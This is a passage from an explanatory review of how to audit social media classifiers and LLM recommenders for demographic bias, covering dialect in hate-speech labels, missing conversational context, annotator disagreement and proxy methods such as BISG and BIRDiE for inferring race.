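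Rai and colleagues matched the two groups only on age and gender, so differences in income, education or region could account for part of the gap, although they say that their matching rules out other variables. De Freitas points out that Black Americans vary widely in education, wealth and cultural identity, and a single label for race hides that variation just as a pooled model hides differences between racial groups. The questionnaire is less of a worry, because Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the PHQ-9 measured depression in the same way across racial groups.

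### Dialect and offensive language

Missing author characteristics can also distort the labels a classifier learns from. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some words that are insults in other varieties are friendly or neutral in it. An annotator who sees only a tweet's text and does not know the dialect may label a greeting as abuse.

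Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the Waseem and Hovy tweets. They then ran the classifiers on other tweets, some in African American English and some in standard American English. The classifiers tended to flag the African American English tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates. A program had estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, so they did not need to know any author's race.

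By itself, this demographic parity gap does not show that the classifiers were wrong, because the tweets in African American English might have contained more abuse. To investigate the cause, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked some annotators to judge tweets from the text alone and told others which dialect each tweet was probably in. Annotators who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so the information about dialect must have changed the labels.

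The experiment shows that a label of "offensive" depends partly on a variable that most datasets leave out. It does not establish which labels were right, because some annotators may have become too cautious and excused abusive tweets. Sap and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author identified as African American.

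Those classifiers were far weaker than current models, so we can't infer the size of today's gap from the one in 2019. Errors in the labels are a longer-lasting problem. If annotators wrongly mark harmless tweets in a dialect as abusive, a better model trained on their labels will reproduce the mistake more faithfully. On a test set with the same mistakes, it will then score higher on those tweets than a model that understands the dialect.

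### Why leaving attributes out does not make a system neutral

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system that never sees anyone's race, age or sex treats everyone alike. They used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had answered a survey by the pollster YouGov. The survey gave nine characteristics for every author, including age, gender, race, education, income and ideology. Each of three language models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) repeatedly received 100 posts and chose ten to recommend. Pagan and colleagues varied the instructions, asking for posts that were, for instance, informative, popular or controversial. They also varied the information the model received, from the text alone up to the text with likes, follower counts and the author's survey answers.

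Even when the models had only the text, they favoured some groups of authors. Authors aged 65 and over wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rejected ones, by 3.5 percentage points. For authors aged 25 to 34, the share was 2.7 points lower among recommended posts. It was 3.8 points higher for authors on the left and 2.6 higher for those on the right, but 4.9 lower for centrists. For Black authors, it was between 1.6 and 2.7 points lower, depending on the model.

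Topic explains the result for age. All three models strongly preferred posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of the posts by authors aged 65 and over but only 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. Suppose a system recommends 15% of these posts and 5% of all others, regardless of anything else. It will recommend 9.9% of the older authors' posts and 6.5% of the younger authors'. An older author's post is then about one and a half times as likely to be recommended, even though the system has no information about age.

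Pagan and colleagues found 78 statistically significant links between an author's characteristics and a model's choices. After they adjusted for the topic, length, tone and other measured features of the posts, the typical link was about a third weaker, 25 links were no longer significant, and three changed direction. The disadvantage of Black authors remained significant only for Claude. The remaining links may come from unmeasured features of language, or from a model inferring an author's background from the text.

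Giving the models like and follower counts generally widened the gaps between groups, as those the models already favoured tended to gain more. Older authors, however, lost part of their advantage. Also giving the models each author's age, race and other characteristics changed little, so a developer who withheld those characteristics would have prevented only a small part of the inequality.

The models' choices also depended on their instructions. The models chose men's and women's posts about equally when Pagan and colleagues asked for popular or engaging posts. When they asked for controversial ones, men's share of the recommended posts was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the rejected ones. No instruction completely removed the differences between groups.

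Whether these differences in visibility are unfair depends on what the system is for. Each post given to a hate speech classifier has a right answer, at least in principle, so an auditor can compare error rates. Recommendations have no such answer, so the auditor can measure only the demographic parity gap. Showing more posts by people who write about news is defensible in a service meant to provide news, but not in one meant to give a fair sample of what users are saying. Author characteristics also explained very little of the variation in which posts the models chose. The strongest of them, ideology, accounted for 0.4%, compared with 4.4% for the post's topic.

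The experiment does not show how much a real feed would favour any group. The authors were older and more centrist than Twitter's users, the models did not tailor their choices to a reader, and newer models may choose differently. Some groups were also very small. Only 17 authors were Asian, and although all three models favoured their posts, this may reflect what those 17 people happened to write. The agreement between the models is only weak evidence against this, because all three were tested on the same posts.

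An attribute can be left out of a system's input and still be kept in the dataset. Pagan and colleagues could measure the gaps only because they knew the authors' characteristics. Without the survey, they would have found that language models favour news, but not which groups' posts were chosen less often as a result. Guessing the authors' groups from their writing would have been risky, since the words that led to a guess could also be the words that led the model to choose the post.

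### When an audit tests the wrong situation

Group labels are not enough if the audit tests a system in conditions unlike those in which people use it. Authorship attribution, which estimates who wrote a text from its style, is an example. Moderators can use it to find banned users who return under new names, and an employer could use it to identify an anonymous critic. *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss and Overdorf, 2025) audited it on Reddit comments.

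Wyss and Overdorf got group labels from flair, the short tags that users of some Reddit forums display beside their names. Flair gives a person's native language in a language-learning forum, and gender or year of birth in others. They trained a program to identify authors, using about 5,000 words of each author's older comments, and tested it on ten newer ones. The program had to choose among 4, 8 or 16 possible authors.

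When the true author was among the candidates, Wyss and Overdorf found no sign of unfairness. The program was about as accurate whatever the candidates' mix of native and non-native English speakers, men and women, or older and younger people, and it did not misattribute one group's comments significantly more often than another's. Wyss and Overdorf acknowledge that this does not prove the rates are equal, but an auditor who tested only this case would probably have passed the program.

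They then removed the true author from the candidates, so every answer had to be wrong. The program tended to choose someone from the same group as the real author. It attributed both women's and men's comments more often to someone of the same gender. With 16 candidates, it also tended to attribute comments to people of the same generation. The tendency was stronger for non-native speakers when all the non-native candidates had the same first language.

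Moderators rarely know that the person they are looking for is on their list, so the second situation is more realistic. If a banned user was a non-native speaker on a mostly English-speaking forum, the other non-native speakers would face more than their share of false accusations. Comparing overall error rates could miss this, because the harm falls on people who did not write the comment. To detect it, the auditor needs to know the accused person's group as well as the author's.

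The study covers a narrow set of people. Authors needed at least 6,280 words of English comments, which favours long-term users and, among non-native speakers, those with good English. They also had to display their characteristics publicly, and people who do so may write differently from those who don't. Wyss and Overdorf left out users whose flair fitted more than one gender category. They could not study combinations, such as older women who are not native speakers, because too few people appeared in more than one of the three datasets.

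### Asking authors who they are

The studies of depression and recommendation surveyed people and linked the answers to their posts, as did four of the 18 suicide-risk studies in García-Martínez and colleagues' review. Surveys give much more reliable information about authors than profiles do, because participants answer a validated questionnaire and state their own race or age.

The main drawback of surveys is the number of participants they need. Tomar's minimum for comparing groups, described in section 1, is 25 cases, so estimating a group's true-positive rate takes 25 members who have the condition. Rai and colleagues give the Black share of the US population as 13.6%. If a survey sample has the same share and 10% of people are depressed, it needs about 1,840 participants to include 25 who are Black and depressed. Even then, a true-positive rate of 40% would have a margin of error of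 about 19 percentage points. Smaller groups, or combinations such as young Black men, need far larger surveys.

Recruiting extra members of small groups is cheaper than enlarging the whole survey. Rai and colleagues instead balanced their sample by discarding most of their White participants, so that half of the final sample was Black. This makes the results equally precise for both groups, but an average over the whole sample needs post-stratification before it can represent Facebook's users or the country.

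Requiring consent also narrows the sample, as it does in data donation, and limits sharing. Pagan and colleagues are not allowed to publish the posts linked to survey answers, so they released their code with an invented dataset in the same format. Other researchers can run the analysis but cannot check its numbers. Rai and colleagues published the average use of each marker at each depression score. These averages identify nobody and let others redraw the comparison between the races, but they do not let anyone train a better model on the posts, which both of the study's critics would need to do to settle their objections.

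## What is lost without the conversation, the moment and the annotator

A dataset can record every author's age, race and sex and still mislabel their posts. Annotators often judge a post without seeing the message it answers, and years after it was written. The publisher then typically releases one label per post and no information about the people who chose it. As with dialect, classifiers can learn labelling mistakes that an audit using the same labels won't detect.

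### The post that a reply answers

In an example from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), "Keep the hell out" answers a post (the parent) asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". An annotator who sees only the reply may call it hostile. Annotators can also miss hostility, since "Great argument!" can be praise or a sneer, depending on the parent. Replies whose meaning depends on the parent were among the false alarms in HateDay.

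Researchers disagree about how often seeing the parent comment changes a label. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of annotators, only one of which saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. The majority label changed for just 13 comments (5.2%), nine to toxic and four to non-toxic. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets along with the earlier tweets in each thread. About three months later, the same pool of workers labelled the tweets alone. The workers called 1,472 tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 800 when they saw the thread.

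The table adds a third case, the news-site comments that Xenos and colleagues had new annotators label with the parent in view.

| | Wikipedia comments | News-site replies | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 250 | 9,903 | 8,018 |
| Context shown | Parent and discussion title | Parent | Earlier tweets in the thread |
| Toxic or abusive when judged alone | 4.4% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Toxic or abusive when judged in context | 6.4% | 1.2% | 10% |

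Part of the disagreement depends on whether changed labels are counted as a share of all posts or only of toxic ones. Most posts are harmless with or without context, so a small share of changed labels can include most of the toxic ones. Xenos and colleagues report that 94.7% of labels stayed the same, but at least five in six of the toxic labels on the news-site replies disappeared. In the experiment by Menini and colleagues, at least 672 labels changed. That is 8.4% of the tweets, not far from the 5.2% on Wikipedia.

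The direction of the change is harder to explain, but swearing probably accounts for much of it. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the label "abusive" was associated with the presence of a swear word, using a coefficient that works like a correlation. It was 0.77 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread, which often showed that friends were joking. Wikipedia editors probably swear less, so there are fewer harmless swear words that annotators would mistake for abuse without context.

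Pavlopoulos and colleagues had only 19 and 23 workers in their two groups, so some of the 13 changes may reflect who was in each group. The news-site labels have the same weakness because different people did the labelling with and without the parent. Menini and colleagues drew annotators for both rounds from one pool, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison, though each label came from only three votes.

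Context matters more in places where abuse is common. The Contextual Abuse Dataset has about 25,000 Reddit comments from forums known for abuse, and its annotators read the whole preceding thread. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) reports that the annotators noted context was critical for a third of the abusive comments.

High scores on labels given without context can be misleading. Menini and colleagues trained BERT separately on labels given to tweets seen alone and on labels given in context. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.89 on the first set and at most 0.77 on the second, even though BERT also received the earlier tweets in the second case. A classifier that reproduced the first set perfectly would flag 1,472 tweets, of which at most 800 (54%) were labelled abusive in context.

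### Why showing a model the parent may not be enough

Supplying the missing text has produced inconsistent gains. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews studies in which adding earlier comments or article titles raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which it did not help or lowered performance.

In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) fine-tuned four multilingual language models to detect hate speech, constructive speech and agreement with the parent post. They used 7,388 replies, most of them to tweets about American politics. The best model's average F1 was 82.0% with the parent and 81.6% without it. Its score for agreement was also almost the same (0.72 and 0.71), although a reader needs the parent to tell what a reply agrees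 with. The models were presumably relying on words in the reply such as "no" or "exactly".

When another model, mmBERT, received the parent, its F1 on hateful replies fell from 0.55 to 0.37, even though its overall score improved slightly, from 79.0% to 79.3%.

Larger models may make better use of a conversation. In *ConVAWG* (2026), which covers abuse of women and girls, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted messages into eight types of behaviour, and its F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.67 when it saw the surrounding dialogue. Smaller models fine-tuned for the task gained little from the context, though the best of them still scored higher than GPT-5.2, at 0.78. But a program generated the dialogues to display the eight behaviours, so they probably contain clearer clues than real ones.

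A capable model can also misread the structure of a conversation. Yue and Vance, in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 mistakes direct address for hostility. Among comments that people had judged harmless, it flagged 12% of those with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

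Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku reported that toxicity rises as conversations go on, while the human labels show a slight fall. When Yue and Vance also showed Haiku the parent comment, the false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply. When Haiku judged comments alone, rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise, which suggests that the word itself was the main cause. When Haiku also saw the parent comment, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter.

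To see how the missing conversation affects labels, a researcher can first count the replies whose parent post is not in the dataset. They can then draw a random sample of those replies, recover as many parents as possible, and have one pool of annotators label each reply with and without its parent. The results should include the number of labels that changed in each direction, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate.

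Xenos and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the reply alone, whether its label is likely to change when annotators see the parent post. Given one context-sensitive post and one other, it ranks the sensitive one higher about 80% of the time. Annotators can use it to choose which parent posts to read, but estimating how often context changes labels still requires a random sample.

### When and where someone wrote a post

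A tourist could write "see you at the Capitol" in 2019 without alarming anyone, but the same words could have caused alarm in the days after the riot there on 6 January 2021. Insults also gain and lose force over time, and *HALTT* (2026) presents a lexicon of hateful terms that traces their changing senses over more than a century. Meaning also varies by place. In American slang, "spaz" often means to lose control, while in Britain it is an insult to disabled people.

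A classifier learns only the words, targets and events of its training period. *Hatevolution* (2025) reports tests of language models on posts from successive years. Between 2017 and 2022, most of the models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising non-hateful ones, so an average over the two classes could hide the decline. Scores also varied sharply from one year to the next, so a test on a single year could overstate or understate a model's performance. Among models trained without deliberately difficult (adversarial) examples, the larger ones did better overall, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best.

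However, changing language may not be the only cause, because F1 also depends on the share of hateful posts in the test set. Suppose a classifier always catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of others. If 40% of the test posts are hateful, its F1 is 0.82 on hateful posts and 0.89 on the rest. If only 20% are hateful, the scores are 0.73 and 0.92, although the classifier has not changed. A fall in the share of hateful posts in the yearly test sets would therefore produce the same pattern. True-positive and false-positive rates do not depend on this share, so reporting them for each year would help to separate the two explanations.

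Evidence about place is more limited. Studies cited in *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that people in different countries interpret toxicity differently, which suggests that a classifier trained on one country's labels will make mistakes in another. Annotators may also come from a different country than the people who wrote the text. The five people who labelled the English tweets for Dencker and colleagues were Danish political science students in their twenties. They were highly proficient in English but may have missed references that an American voter would catch.

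Detecting drift takes a new random sample of posts from each period. Annotators should also label some of the original posts in the same batch, because otherwise a change in the annotators' standards could look like a change in the classifier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true-positive rate from 80% to 70%, a researcher needs about 290 hateful posts from each period. At HateDay's prevalence of 0.7%, that means labelling about 41,000 posts each time. A quarterly check would be beyond most research budgets, though not beyond a large platform's.

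The same test works for places if the dataset records them, but few do, and platforms remove much of the metadata that would help. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) has a more useful design. Its Reddit comments are in six languages and come from threads about 15 major events between 2020 and 2023, such as the earthquakes in Turkey. Researchers can compare a model's errors by event and language, and can read the earlier comments in the thread.

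### Who chose the label

Most datasets combine annotators' judgments by majority vote. The invented example below has five annotators, two of whom belong to the group the posts are about.

| | Outsider 1 | Outsider 2 | Outsider 3 | Member 1 | Member 2 | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly use of a reclaimed slur | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Acceptable | Acceptable | Toxic |
| Coded insult | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Toxic | Toxic | Acceptable |
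| Crude joke | Toxic | Acceptable | Toxic | Toxic | Acceptable | Toxic |

The two members agree on the first two posts and lose both votes. The reclaimed slur and the crude joke have the same label in the published data, although the vote on the slur split exactly along group lines and the vote on the joke did not. Publishing the vote counts would not distinguish them, because both votes were three to two. A classifier that reproduced all three labels would score 100% on this dataset while contradicting the members on the two posts where they agree.

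A small demographic group rarely has a majority on a panel of randomly chosen annotators. If 13.6% of annotators are Black, matching the US population, about 48% of random panels of five would have no Black member, and only 2% would have three or more.

Annotators' race may matter less than their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower racism ratings to the five posts that expressed prejudice against Black people (correlation −0.57). The correlation was −0.47 for support for unrestricted offensive speech and −0.44 for conservative politics. Black annotators rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how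 racist they found them. A dataset that recorded only annotators' race would miss most of this variation.

The results for African American English are weaker. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating such posts as racist, and Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, however, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore do less to correct the labelling of dialect than telling annotators which dialect they are reading. Both studies had only American participants, and the first had only five posts of each kind.

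Suvarna and colleagues compared harm ratings from members of eight targeted groups, such as Muslims, women and Black Americans, with ratings from outsiders. Three members and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of 6,822 posts. Some of that disagreement would occur between any two sets of three people, but its direction depended on the target. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not in posts about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people, and more often missed harm in posts about Asians. One language model wrote the posts and another wrote the conversations around some of them, so the rate for real posts may differ.

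Dropping disputed posts hides disagreement as well. Dencker and colleagues excluded a tweet when three annotators gave three different answers, which removed 640 of 5,839 English pairs (11%). Leaving out these hard cases probably raised the models' scores. Schouten and colleagues examined the disagreements in their own test set and concluded that many were defensible readings of an ambiguous comment.

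An auditor who has every individual vote can calculate how often each annotator departs from the majority, a measure that *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) calls isolation. If the dataset also records annotators' backgrounds, the auditor can compare isolation between groups and check whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Without the backgrounds, the auditor can still find annotators who regularly dissent together, but cannot tell what they have in common. If the dataset has only the merged label, the auditor cannot detect disagreement among annotators without having a new panel relabel a sample.

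### What researchers can recover later

Some of this context can be recovered from other sources. A researcher who knows a post's date can look up that week's news, and post IDs on some platforms, including TikTok, contain the time of posting. Conversations are harder to recover. In August and September 2019, Menini and colleagues used tweet IDs to look up an existing dataset of about 100,000 labelled tweets. They retrieved 38% of those labelled abusive and 55% of the others, so the abusive share fell from 32% to 25%. Deleted tweets also left gaps in the remaining threads, so a reply could appear to answer the wrong message.

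| Context | Can researchers recover it later? | What to save at collection |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and thread | Partly, until someone deletes the posts | Text of the parent and IDs of the whole thread |
| Time of posting | Yes, if the post's ID includes it | Exact timestamp |
| Events and slang of the time | Mostly, given a date and a place | Date, language and place |
| Author's location | Rarely | Any location the platform supplies, even if only a region |
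| Each annotator's vote | Only if the publisher kept the file | All votes, with a pseudonym for each annotator |
| Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs | Only by contacting the same people again | A short questionnaire |

Saving the annotators' votes takes almost no extra work, because the publisher already needs them to calculate the majority. The questionnaire can also be short. In their second study, Sap and colleagues replaced each full attitude scale with its single most informative question. Storing the parent's text needs more care, because the platforms' deletion rules apply to it too. A researcher who has to delete it can keep the labels that annotators gave after seeing it, along with a note of whether they needed it.

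## Measuring disparities when authors' groups must be inferred

Researchers usually cannot look up the race of a post's author. Unless they survey authors, they must infer group labels from a proxy, an observed variable such as surname, place or dialect that stands in for an unrecorded attribute. Some of the inferred labels will be wrong, and these errors can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

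Much of the theory comes from lending. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, yet the law forbids them to discriminate by race, so regulators have had to estimate applicants' race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, report that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities. The research that followed applies to any audit in which people's groups are unknown, including audits of social media.

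### Inferring race from names and places

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the place where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula as

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

where P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to race *r*, P(*g* | *r*) is the share of everyone of race *r* who lives in place *g*, and the sum runs over all races. Both shares come from census tables. Suppose that 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans but only 0.5 in every 10,000 White Americans. A resident with that surname is Black with probability (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 73%.

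BISG assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname may live near one another, which would break this assumption. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) note in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* that the census tables list only surnames that occur at least 100 times, which leaves out many minority surnames, and that the census often undercounts minority groups.

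### Inferring groups from profiles and posts

Social media profiles contain other clues, such as display names, short biographies, pictures and posts. *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* (O'Connor, Golder and colleagues, 2024) reviews 74 studies that tried to use such clues on Twitter. Reported accuracy ranged from 51% to 97% for gender and from 43% to 86% for age, but the studies' data and measures differed too much to rank the methods fairly. Of the 44 studies that developed their own gender classifier, 41 allowed only male and female. Fifteen of the 74 studies did not report whether or how they removed companies and bots.

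In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 263 American users of X. They gave the model progressively more of each profile and counted how often it chose the correct gender, racial category (out of five) and age group (out of six).

| Information given to the model | Age group | Gender | Race | All three |
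|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| and biography | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| and one tweet | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| and two more tweets | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| and profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

Gender is easy to guess from a name, but age is hard to guess from any of the profile information. Even with the whole profile, the model got gender, age and race all right for fewer than half of the users, so an audit of a group such as young Black women would rely mostly on wrong labels.

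Results on ordinary accounts would probably be worse. Yang and colleagues looked for users who had posted about their own birthdays, and they excluded anyone whose age, gender or race was unclear. The correct answers for race were also inferences, which annotators drew mainly from the users' selfies. The last row of the table therefore measures partly how well a model agrees with people who looked at the same pictures. (That row comes from the older GPT-4o, because Yang and colleagues could not send images to GPT-5.)

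Authors' characteristics are much harder to infer from posts alone. Pagan and colleagues also asked the three language models from their recommendation experiment to infer these characteristics from the text of a post, and compared the answers with what the authors had told YouGov. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to answer for between 76% and 99% of posts, depending on the characteristic. Claude usually answered, and it was right about race 79% of the time. But 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have been equally accurate. Claude correctly identified 96% of the White authors, 17% of the Black ones, 22% of the Hispanic ones and at most 3% of each remaining group. Guessing at random among the six categories would have correctly identified 17% of each group.

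Claude did better than always guessing the most common answer by a useful margin only for gender (69% against 54%), and slightly better for ideology (35% against 31%). GPT-5 did better by the same comparison in Yang and colleagues' test. Only 34% of their users were White, so its 69% accuracy from names alone reflects real skill. Stronger models have come out since both tests and may infer more from a profile, but they can't use clues that the profile doesn't contain.

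Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models only a username and let them search the web. They compared the answers with the self-reports of 1,384 people surveyed in 2018. Gender was the easiest characteristic to infer and political orientation the hardest, and GPT-4o was significantly less accurate about the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. Almost every accuracy score exceeded 50%, but that can be easy to achieve. One age category covered everyone from 25 to 64, so always choosing it would probably have exceeded 50% too.

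Researchers can reduce the errors by labelling fewer people. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), an earlier paper by Pagan and colleagues, two models read each X author's biography and recent posts, and the researchers kept a label only if both models gave it. This removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors that both make for the same reason. Without biographies, the method's detection rate for minority status fell to about 30%, too low for the planned analysis.

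Authors sometimes state their own group. *AskDoc* (2025) extracted such statements from posts asking for medical advice, where people often write "22M" for a man of 22. About 92% of the posts gave an age, but only 19.2% gave a race. These statements are usually correct, but people may mention their race mainly when they think it bears on their symptoms. If so, race is missing not at random (MNAR), and the posts that include it do not represent the rest well.

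### How wrong labels shrink or widen a gap

Suppose a platform removes 20% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's, and each group wrote the same number of posts. A proxy assigns 80% of each group's posts to the right group, whether or not the platform removed them. The posts labelled A are then 80% from group A and 20% from group B, so their removal rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. The rate for posts labelled B is 12%. The auditor reports a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

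The measured gap shrinks further if one group is small. If group A wrote only a tenth of the posts, just 31% of the posts the same proxy labelled A would come from A, and the rest would come from B. The measured rates would be 13.1% for A and 10.3% for B, which most readers would consider nearly equal.

Suppose that an auditor infers authors' groups from dialect, and that dialect itself triggers removal. In group A, 60% of posts are in the dialect, and in group B 10% are. The platform removes 30% of dialect posts and 5% of others, whoever wrote them. It removes 20% of group A's posts (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%) and 7.5% of group B's, a gap of 12.5 points. An auditor who treats every dialect post as A's and every other post as B's will report removal rates of 30% and 5%, a gap of 25 points.

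If the groups are equal in size, dialect identifies the right one for 75% of posts, so the two proxies are about equally accurate, yet one nearly halves the gap and the other doubles it. A proxy's accuracy is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust an audit, or even whether it overstates or understates the gap. The 25 points correctly measure how differently the platform treats the dialect, which is what Davidson and colleagues measured in their study of African American English, but it is wrong to report them as a gap between Black and White authors.

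*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) uses the same mechanism to explain the exaggerated disparities in lending. In its example, a lender approves every applicant in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30% do. With equal numbers of applicants in each neighbourhood, the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. Assigning every applicant to their neighbourhood's majority group changes these rates to 100% and 0%, because it counts successful disadvantaged applicants as advantaged and unsuccessful advantaged applicants as disadvantaged.

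Auditors often use regression to compare groups after adjusting for other variables, such as a post's topic or length. Xin and colleagues show that when proxy labels replace true ones in a regression with no other variables, each group's coefficient becomes an average of the true groups' coefficients, weighted by each true group's share of that label. This usually pulls minority groups' results towards the majority's, but with three or more groups it can also create a gap between groups whose true results are equal. Suppose a platform removes 15% of Black authors' posts and 5% of both White and Hispanic authors' posts. If 20% of the posts labelled Hispanic and 5% of those labelled White come from Black authors, the measured rates are 7% for Hispanic authors and 5.5% for White authors, though the true rate for both is 5%.

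Xin and colleagues then linked North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, to the car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. The proxy's errors varied with the area's racial make-up and wealth, and were still correlated with premiums after adjustment. Estimates based on the proxy understated some disparities and overstated others. The result is immediately useful because Colorado and New York are developing insurance rules that contemplate proxies for race.

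### Using probabilities instead of labels

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of using a proxy. The thresholded estimator assigns a person to a group if the probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off of at least 50%, drops everyone who passes the cut-off for neither group, and compares the average outcomes. On mortgage data it generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues propose, counts everyone partly in each group. Someone with a 73% probability of being Black adds 0.73 of a person to the Black average and 0.27 to the others:

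weighted rate for group *u* = Σ P(*A* = *u* | *Z*) × *Y* / Σ P(*A* = *u* | *Z*)

Here *A* is the person's true group, *Z* is the proxy, and *Y* is 1 if the platform removed the post and 0 if not. In a large sample, the estimator's error is

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(*A* = *u*), *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*A* = *u*)

The term 1(*A* = *u*) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance compares people with the same proxy value. If the platform removes members' posts more often than those of non-members with the same surname or dialect, the covariance is positive and the estimated rate is too low. If it treats members and non-members with the same proxy value alike, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right. (The minus sign matters. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues leave it out when they restate the formula, which would reverse the direction of the error.)

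The weighted estimator therefore suits the dialect example, where dialect alone determines an author's chance of removal, and it gives the correct gap of 12.5 points. In the 80% proxy example it gives removal rates of 16.8% and 13.2%, a gap of 3.6 points, which is further from the truth than the 6 points from simple labels. An auditor who suspects that a platform discriminates in ways the proxy does not capture should expect weighting to understate the disparity.

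*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which makes nearly the opposite assumption. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. If outcomes differ between surnames that are more and less common among Black people, race must then account for the difference.

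BIRDiE starts from BISG probabilities and estimates the outcome for each race. It then uses each person's own outcome to revise the probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. For example, suppose 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters are Democrats. If a voter is equally likely to be Black or White, learning that they are a Democrat raises the probability that they are Black from 50% to 78%.

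With a proxy that takes only two values, BIRDiE's assumption reduces to a pair of equations. In the example of the 80% proxy, the auditor solves 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 18% and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 12%, which gives the true rates, *a* = 20% and *b* = 10%. The table applies each approach to both examples.

| Gap in removals, in percentage points | Proxy right 80% of the time | Dialect triggers removal |
|---|---|---|
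| True gap | 10 | 12.5 |
| Assign each post to its likelier group | 6 | 25 |
| Weight by probability | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| Assume the proxy matters only through the group | 10 | 45.5 |

The last figure comes from removal rates of 36.5% and −9%. A negative rate is impossible, so we can tell that the assumption is false here, but with thousands of surnames and places, a false assumption may produce plausible numbers.

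McCartan and colleagues warn that BIRDiE can fail if people discriminate by name, or if the racial categories are broad. Both problems could arise on social media. Users who see a foreign-looking name may report the account's posts more often. The category "Asian" includes people named Nguyen and people named Patel, who may write in different languages that a moderation system does not handle equally well. Surname would then predict removal within a single racial category. McCartan and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis, but they say it only partly addresses the problem.

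Place can cause similar problems, since where people live affects what they write about. For such cases, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests a simpler method that drops place and uses surname alone, but its estimates are less precise.

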